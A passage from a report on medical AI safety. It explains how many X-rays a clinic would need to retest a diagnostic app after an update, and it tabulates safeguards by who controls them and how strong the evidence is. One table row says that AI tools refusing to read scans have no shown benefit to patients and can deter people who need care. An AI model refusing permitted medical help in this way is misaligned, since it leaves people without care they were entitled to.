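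Retesting needs more cases than a small clinic is likely to have. Suppose the app found 18 of 20 pneumonias in the clinic's first test. Its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 70% to 97%, so a fall to 16 of 20 after an update would prove little. Reliably detecting a drop from 90% to 80% would take about 200 X-rays with pneumonia for each version, or about 2,000 X-rays for each version if one in ten shows pneumonia. Running both versions on the same X-rays might halve the number, but the app company is still better placed to retest because it has many clinics as customers. The patient and the emergency doctor, who use a consumer chatbot, usually can't test a new version before it replaces the old one.

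### Safeguards by controller and evidence

The table grades the evidence that each safeguard improves care, which is a stricter test than whether a company has adopted it.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policies | Model developer | None; medical tools have reached the public anyway |
| Disclaimers | Model developer, product maker | Weak; small surveys of what people say they would do, with mixed results |
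| Refusing to read scans | Model developer, product maker | None on patients' outcomes; can deter people who need care |
| Declining uncertain readings | Model developer, product maker | Moderate on test questions; none on patients' outcomes |
| Asking for missing history | Model developer, product maker | Moderate; more accurate diagnoses in a randomised study |
| Fixed alerts for urgent lab values | Product maker | Untested in consumer chatbots |
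| A fixed reading procedure | Deployer | Strong for one mammography program; none for chatbots |
| Approved tools and bans on public chatbots | Deployer | Expert advice only |
| Training staff | Deployer | Mixed; helps doctors use good advice, but they still follow bad advice |
| Testing locally and after each update | Product maker, deployer | Indirect; models' behaviour does change between versions |
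| Forming an opinion before asking | Clinician | Mixed; the order made no significant difference in one chatbot trial |
| Checking the answer with a professional | Patient | Untested, and often impossible when she most needs it |
| Mandatory reports of serious harm | Regulator | Weak; depends on someone noticing, and does not cover chatbots outside device law |
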